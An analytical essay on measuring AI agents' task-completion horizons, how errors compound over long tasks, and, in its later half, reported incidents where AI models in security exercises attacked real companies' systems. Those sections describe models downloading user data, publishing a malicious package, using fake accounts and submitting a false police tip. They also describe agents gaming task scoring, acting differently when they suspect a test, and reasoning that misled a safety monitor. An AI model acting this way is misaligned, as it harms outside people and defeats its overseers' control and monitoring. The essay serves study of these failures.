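METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, devised the time horizon metric and describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt a set of tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours. Agents then attempt each task several times, and software checks the results.

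METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. In a March analysis of the method, METR (2026) gives a formula that can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. It is 80% when t equals h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, the fitted 50% horizon was 12 hours and the 80% horizon was a little over an hour, which makes β about 0.6.

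The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it works without help. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete. A 50% horizon also does not mean that an agent has an even chance of success on every task of that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR would not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once.

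### From one hour to a working week

METR's first results, in March 2025, showed that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has been faster since 2023. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which expanded the task set from 170 to 228, estimated a doubling time of 131 days for that period.

| Model | METR first reported it | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
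|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, guessed in January that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative.

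In November, METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

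### Uncertain horizons and a steadier trend

The trend is more certain than any single time horizon. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. Its staff estimated the times for the rest, and about a fifth of such estimates are wrong by more than a factor of four.

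The estimate also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. When METR recalculated it as if Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though this hypothetical model is strictly better than the real one. The real model's occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, which raised the predicted success rate on long tasks. Leaving out tasks that are publicly available online cut the estimate to about seven hours, almost entirely because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a few public research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

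Most of METR's alternative analyses lower the recent horizons, but some corrections raise them. METR ignores people's failed attempts when it calculates a task's length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), found that including those attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis.

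Even if time horizons could be measured exactly, a tenfold increase would represent a larger advance at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared how long tasks take humans with how difficult they were for 26 AI systems. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were only slightly more difficult for the systems, so moving from three minutes to 30 is a much smaller advance than moving from 30 minutes to five hours.

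Agents may also have achieved some of the successes by gaming the scoring. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of the scored successes illegitimate for this reason.

### A constant failure rate

A 50% success rate is too low for most work, so an employer needs to know how long a task can be before the agent becomes unreliable. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple answer. Suppose that every minute of a task, measured in human time, carries the same risk of a fatal mistake. Success then decays like a radioactive element, and the 50% horizon h is its half-life:

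P(success) = 0.5^(t/h)

Doubling a task's length squares the probability of success, so an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Solving for the length at which success has probability p gives h × ln p / ln 0.5. For a horizon of 16 hours:

- at 80%, 16 hours × 0.322 = about 5 hours
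- at 99%, 16 hours × 0.0145 = about 14 minutes

The formula fitted METR's early data about as well as the logistic curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon was about 0.25, reasonably close to the predicted 0.322. For Opus 4.6, it is about 0.1. Part of that shortfall comes from the flattened curve and errors in the task lengths, but after METR adjusted for those errors, several curves still gave ratios between 0.17 and 0.23.

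In January 2026 Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a formula that lets the risk change over the course of a task:

P(success) = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's model. If k is less than 1, the risk falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Every model had a k below 1, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, while people had about 0.37. This persuaded Ord, who gave up the constant rate two weeks later (in Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, k is typically about 0.6). With the 50% horizon held at 16 hours, the three values give very different pictures:

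| | k = 1 (constant rate) | k = 0.6 (typical model) | k = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours | 45 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 14 minutes | 50 seconds | under a second |
| Success on 64-hour tasks | 6% | 20% | 31% |

The constant rate therefore underestimates reliability on very long tasks and probably overestimates it on short ones. The figures in the 99% row are not realistic estimates, because they extrapolate the formula far beyond the data, and people can obviously do some things reliably for longer than a second. Hamilton's curve and METR's fit about equally well, but according to Ord, Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing such curves where failures are very rare could take more than 10,000 tasks. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, partly because a few broken tasks would distort it.

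It is also unclear whether agents become less likely to fail as a task proceeds. METR's data records whether each attempt succeeded, not when it went wrong, so the evidence for falling risk comes from comparing short tasks with long ones. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern. Suppose half the tasks carry a 1% chance of failure in each hour and the other half a 50% chance. The agent then succeeds at 75% of one-hour tasks, 45% of ten-hour tasks and 41% of twenty-hour tasks. The decline slows sharply, although the hourly risk within each task never changes. GPT-5 always solved or never solved many of the tasks, which suggests that a good deal of the effect comes from mixtures like this. Differences in skill may explain some of the same pattern in the people's results.

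### How one mistake leads to another

Ord's model treats a task as a series of steps that must all succeed. If each step succeeds with probability p, an agent has an even chance of completing ln 0.5 / ln p steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. As Sinha and co-authors (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, an improvement that would barely show up on a test of single steps lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. This helps explain how horizons can double every few months while scores on short tests rise slowly.

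But the calculation assumes that errors are independent, and Sinha and co-authors found that they are not. They gave language models a task that required no planning. On each turn, the models had to look up words in a dictionary they had been given, which matched words to numbers, and add the numbers to a running total. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers edited the history in the context window to include more or fewer wrong answers. The more mistakes a model saw in its own earlier turns, the more likely it was to make another. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning models largely avoided it.

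Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of error on each step until its first mistake, and a 5% chance on each step after that. Over 100 steps it will make about 2.5 errors on average, compared with one if the rate stayed at 1%. Its chance of a perfect run is 37% in both cases. But if mistakes can be repaired, the agent has more than twice as many to find, and each one it misses continues to affect its later work.

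An agent's ability to correct its mistakes partly offsets the way they accumulate over a long task. Few mistakes in software ruin a project immediately. A wrong edit does no lasting harm if the agent reverts it a minute later, but it can ruin the project if two hundred later edits depend on it. Success therefore depends mainly on how many errors go unnoticed and for how long, which the length of the task predicts only roughly.

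*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examines what goes wrong as tasks get longer. Its benchmark, HORIZON, defines a task's length as the smallest number of useful actions that could complete it. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 has a length of eight, even if an agent takes more actions. The researchers lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together, then collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. A language model sorted the failures into seven overlapping categories.

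As tasks grew longer, planning and memory failures made up a larger share of all failures. In one planning failure, an agent moving a database deleted the backup before the data had finished transferring, so it could not undo the move. Many of the other examples involve a false belief about the state of the system. One agent did not register that a command had been refused for lack of permission, and it issued further commands that depended on the first having worked.

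Wang and colleagues infer that larger models alone will not fix this and that agents need better planning, memory and control. Their evidence shows which failures became more common in 2025 models as tasks got longer. It gives little indication of how fast newer models reduce those failures, and METR's horizons have grown several-fold since then. The labels are also somewhat unreliable, since two human experts who checked 40 runs agreed only moderately, scoring 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

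Task length affects performance much more in some kinds of work than in others. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open models in 23,392 attempts at 396 tasks, which would take a person from under five minutes to over two hours. In software engineering, the average partial score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. In document processing, such as merging spreadsheets with different layouts, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A long document task may consist of many similar operations on separate files, so a mistake in one need not affect the next, whereas a mistake in one part of a program can break several others.

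In the same study, adding a memory of past events to the agents helped none of the ten models on long tasks and hurt most of them. On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, keeping a model's earlier reasoning greatly improved its score. Sinha's experiment suggests one reason for the difference, which is that a record of past work also preserves past mistakes.

Khanal and colleagues also report that the strongest models had the most "meltdowns", in up to 19% of attempts, and attribute this to the models' more ambitious strategies. This finding is weaker because the software flagged a meltdown when the agent's last five tool calls suddenly became more varied. That method would miss an agent stuck repeating one call, and it might wrongly flag a capable agent that moved from reading files to editing and testing them.

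### Half a million lines in 11 days

Jarred Sumner describes the clearest achievement on a long project in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026). Bun, which Sumner created and Anthropic bought in December 2025, is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. Working under a single engineer, Claude translated Bun's code, about 535,000 lines, from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days.

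That is about 34 lines a minute, day and night, too fast for one person to read carefully. Under the constant-rate model, the translation should have been almost certain to fail. If the old program had a thousand parts, and each translated part had a 20% chance of containing a mistake, the chance of no mistakes would be about one in 10⁹⁷.

A translation has an advantage that most work lacks, because the old program already defines the right answer. For any input, somebody can run both versions and compare the results. An agent can work in a short loop:

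1. It translates one part of the program.
2. The compiler, the software that turns source code into a runnable program, checks the part and lists errors by file and line. Rust's compiler is unusually strict and rejects many mistakes in the use of memory that a Zig program would reveal only by crashing.
3. The agent fixes those errors and runs the existing tests. Bun's tests are themselves largely written in JavaScript and TypeScript, so they can test the new version without first being translated.
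4. A failed test shows what the program did and what it should have done, and the agent tries again.

With this loop, mistakes hardly accumulate. About 200 of the thousand parts would be faulty at first, and if the compiler and tests caught 99% of the faults, two would remain. A project twice as long would end up with four faults instead of becoming impossible. The quality of the result then depends on the faults that the checks miss, which are harder to deal with because nothing reports them.

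The loop also lets an agent work with a less accurate world model. An agent that can run the program in seconds does not have to predict exactly what an edit will do. It still needs some expectations to choose a sensible fix, but running the program exposes the wrong ones almost at once. The agents that rewrote ARC-AGI-3 games as programs had the same advantage, because they could compare each prediction with a recorded grid. In Bun's case, the feedback came from tests that people had written years earlier, and the 11 days do not include that work.

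The project is strong evidence that agents can carry out a very large job when its goal is precise and its parts can be checked, but much weaker evidence that an agent could have designed Bun or decided that moving it to Rust was worthwhile.

### Work that no test can grade

In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work and graded the results by hand. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that all six fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees on every task. Measured against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two models score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

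An average of 82% suggests that the models are fairly competent, and much of this work might be useful to someone willing to correct it. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, though, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to identify the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

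Programming shows a similar gap when people's standards replace tests. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October, grades a change to a program by whether the project's maintainer would accept it. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published in November. Maintainers have to work with the code afterwards, and a change that passes every test can still duplicate existing code, alter more than anyone asked for, or be hard for the next person to understand.

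One explanation for the gap is that the models lack checkable feedback, both at work and in training. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every attempt, and software can score millions of attempts to pass a test but not attempts to choose a good research question. OpenAI has reported that its own models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

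But feedback from tests cannot be the whole explanation. METR found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. The work is the same, but people also judge it on requirements that the tests do not cover.

Many of those requirements are unstated. Epoch's employees know which results their readers already have and what earlier reports looked like. A new employee does not, and neither does a model given only the task. METR makes the same point about its timings, which come from people without background knowledge of the project. A person who knows the code might finish a two-hour task much sooner. The data-centre result fits this explanation, because a contractor also starts with little background. To the extent that missing background is the problem, better instructions and access to past work should help, and the models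 may not need new abilities.

Judgement is harder to supply in a prompt. An agent that prefers its own draft to someone else's better one cannot reliably improve by revising, since it may discard the better version. Poor judgement could also explain why agents settle for a first attempt, because an agent that finds nothing wrong with a draft has no reason to write a second. In Bun's case, a failed test would have forced another attempt. To decide whether a report is good enough, an agent has to predict how an informed reader will react, and it gets no quick correction if the prediction is wrong.

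For its November update, METR tested this sort of judgement directly by asking models to design new evaluations of AI. Its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving here too. Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs were useful, unless a design can meet the bar without being useful. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish, because somebody has to read every answer and readers may disagree.

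## Agents that mistook real systems for a test

An agent can predict exactly what a command will do and still be wrong about whose computer it will affect. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models attacked real organisations' systems during security exercises. The company had told the models that they had no internet access. It first mainly blamed the set-up of the exercises, but after further experiments it judged that the models had also been misaligned, meaning they had acted against their developer's intentions.

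### Four exercises that reached the internet

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve hidden information, called the flag. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, the instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where the model could look for the flag, but a configuration error had left a route to the internet open. Anthropic added the fourth incident in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. A search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

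Claude Opus 4.7 spent most of its run attacking its intended target, a fictional company, without finding the flag. It then found a real company with almost the same name. In its written reasoning, it mentioned a real website and 433 real users, but it assumed the company was part of the exercise because the names matched and it could reach the site. It downloaded user records, deleted an account and stopped only when the site no longer responded. The same mistake about the same company occurred in four separate runs.

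Claude Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python users install software. It noticed that the site's protection against bots looked like the real internet, and wrote that if so, publishing there would be a real attack and "NOT okay". But it then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026, which it took as proof that the scene was staged. PyPI removed the package less than an hour after the model published it, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. The model took them for scripted actors and went on to access one company's live database.

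An internal research model lost its target when the target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model then used about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet it had found was real. It saw genuine security certificates, but some replies seemed too fast, and it concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet. It assumed neighbouring computers were other contestants' targets and broke into one. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name. Anthropic later replayed that moment, and the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, so its stopping may have been partly luck.

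In the remaining incident, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the exercise, but a second configuration error had disabled the command for doing so. It tried to give up seven more times, then gained control of an outsider's machine, changed the machine's settings and read one person's personal information. It mentioned the possibility that it was attacking an unrelated party in only 1% of its recorded thoughts.

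### A wrong belief or a wrong priority

A simple model separates two ways in which an agent could go wrong. Let p be the probability that the target is real, B the benefit of acting if it is simulated, and H the harm if it is real. Acting is worthwhile only if (1 − p)B is greater than pH, which means

p < B / (B + H)

If the harm from acting on a real system is 100 times as large as the benefit, the agent should stop once the probability that the system is real passes about 1%. An agent with a wrong belief underestimates that probability, and better evidence corrects this. An agent with a wrong priority gives the harm too little weight, so it continues even when its own estimate is above 1%, and better evidence doesn't change that.

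In July, Anthropic blamed the incidents mainly on a false belief that the operators had given the models, and called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* similarly traces them to the faulty set-up, not to any model's decision to break out.

This explanation is somewhat persuasive, because security exercises often imitate real systems closely and a model has reason to trust its instructions. But enough contrary evidence should outweigh that trust. Suppose the instructions leave only a 0.1% chance that the internet is real, and each independent observation is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Ten observations raise the probability to 51%, and 15 raise it to 97%. Four are enough to pass the 1% limit, so a careful agent would stop long before it concluded that the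 target was real.

Mythos 5 hardly changed its stated view. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the run in isolation, and they judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly made that judgment in only 1% of its actions. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the bias, since the copies had not read the instructions and were answering a direct question.

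The change in the model's answers during the run is harder to excuse. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers that acknowledged this peaked at about 88% soon after the model chose its plan, then fell to about 15% by action 250. It was near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400, although by then the model had seen far more of the real internet. Agents that held on to a false theory of an ARC-AGI-3 game made a similar mistake, but theirs could not harm anyone outside the game. Compaction also affected the share, which fell to near zero after the first compaction and jumped to about 40% after the second.

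The best evidence for a wrong priority comes from Anthropic's replays of the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. Adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of them. When the model conceded some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it went back to claiming certainty in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange it lowered its estimate of the chance of harm from 5% to between 1% and 2% without new evidence.

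The model did stop the original upload whenever a tool result explicitly identified the host as being on the public internet, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. It behaved like an agent that stops only when it is nearly certain that its target is real. If that threshold were 95%, the agent would be giving the harm to strangers one nineteenth of the weight it gave to the flag.

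Opus 4.7 already described its target as real, so it had a different false belief, about permission. The table shows how often it engaged with the real company's site when Anthropic replayed part of its run with different additions:

| Addition | Replays that engaged with the site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23% |
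| A forceful prohibition in the operator's instructions | 0% |

Most of the 23% involved only reading. Opus 4.7 therefore gave real weight to permission when a cue raised the question, but in replays without one it questioned ownership or authorisation only 1.5% of the time.

A reminder of the exercise's limits stopped Mythos 5 immediately in 90% of replays when it was the latest item in the context window, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns followed it. Seeing its own earlier actions seems to have made the agent more likely to continue, much as seeing earlier mistakes made further mistakes more likely in Sinha's experiment. A change of belief would not explain why the same reminder became less effective so quickly.

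The same kind of behaviour also occurred when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

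### Anthropic's revised judgement

By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models were misaligned in two ways. Their reasoning was biased, in that they interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and they were reckless, pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they did.

The experiments support this judgement well for Mythos 5. The case against the early Opus 4.6 is weaker, because it repeatedly tried to quit and the operators' error stopped it. The lack of an exit probably affected the research model too. When Anthropic offered it a way to end the task without penalty, it quit in every replay within four turns of finding its target gone.

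Anthropic also admits that in July it relied too heavily on the models' own statements about what they believed. Those statements changed with how people asked. Mythos 5 normally acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, but this rose to 27% when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that operators would not read.

Anthropic therefore examined the network's internal activity, using a tool that translates it into plain language. Mythos 5 had explicitly described the environment as simulated in 234 of its actions. For 44 of these (19%), the translation indicated that the environment was real. The mismatch might reflect a hidden doubt, but the translations sometimes contain fabricated details, and Anthropic calls the results inconclusive. Anthropic also only read the activity, whereas Li and colleagues edited Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board to check that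 the network used it.

"It believed it was in a simulation" has no single clear meaning here, because what the model wrote, what its internal activity encoded and what it acted on may all have differed. The records show that its stated belief was poorly justified, but not that it knew the system was real and lied.

### Telling a test from real use

Developers had already found that models could recognise tests. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported this about Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic withheld the full results of some tests on Claude Haiku 4.5, including scenarios about blackmail and attempted murder, because the model so often wrote that it was being evaluated. Willison (2025) quotes the company as saying that it does not trust those results to represent behaviour in real situations. According to Upstox, Claude Opus 4.6 complied moderately more with safety expectations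 when it suspected a test.

These findings come from situations that were tests. A model that called everything a test would always be right in them, so the findings show little about whether models can recognise real use. The four incidents provide some evidence from real use, and the models did badly at recognising it.

In the hacking exercises, believing the situation was simulated made harmful actions more likely. Anthropic's 2025 research on what it calls agentic misalignment found the opposite effect, with a model misbehaving less when it said it was in a test than when it said the situation was real. A plausible explanation is that a model may see a blackmail scenario as a test of its conduct, which gives it a reason to behave well. In a hacking exercise, a model that thinks the situation is simulated may instead conclude that nobody can get hurt.

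Training may encourage agents to assume they are in a test, because many training environments imitate websites and applications. In one training task, Mythos 5 decided to pay with a colleague's card because it believed it was in a sandbox. It was right, but a model that learns to act this way will do damage when it is wrong. Anthropic had also removed from Mythos 5's training some exercises that reward a model for accepting failure, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy. Anthropic now considers removing them a mistake.

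When Anthropic recreated the exercise with a simulated internet, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% and 33% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models were less likely to conclude that the environment was fake, and less likely to cause harm even when they reached that conclusion. But whenever they took a severely harmful action, they had correctly described the environment as simulated, so the test can't show how they would act if they mistook the real internet for a simulation. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise evaluations.

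### Other companies and a false police tip

Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases, such as models submitting sensitive forms on real websites and working around data access restrictions. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of these cases minimal, but it responded to them by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

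The best-known case began on July 18, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model used a form on a Philadelphia police site to suggest that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it from Anthropic in October.

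Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to persistence, in which a model works around an obstacle when it should stop. The police tip looks different, since submitting a form was a natural way to carry out the assigned task. The model either failed to consider that someone might read the tip or gave that possibility too little weight. The operators were also partly responsible, because they had sent the model to live pages.

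### How capability enlarges the mistake

An agent can carry out actions just as skillfully when it is wrong about whether they affect real systems. Mythos 5 took hundreds of actions looking for an email address and a phone number to register with PyPI, and it kept finding new approaches when one failed. Recovering from errors usually makes an agent more useful, but here it let the agent carry out a mistaken plan on real systems. By contrast, when an agent in Vending-Bench wrongly reported a cybercrime to the FBI, its emails never left the simulation.

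Greater capability can therefore increase the expected harm even if mistakes become rarer. If a new model makes this mistake half as often but does ten times as much harm each time, the expected harm is five times as large. But capability is not the only factor. Of the three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, it rated the one involving Opus 4.7, the oldest of the models involved, as having the most serious impact.

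A capable model's explanations can also mislead the software meant to catch it. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 transcript through a monitor that uses another Claude model to look for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%.
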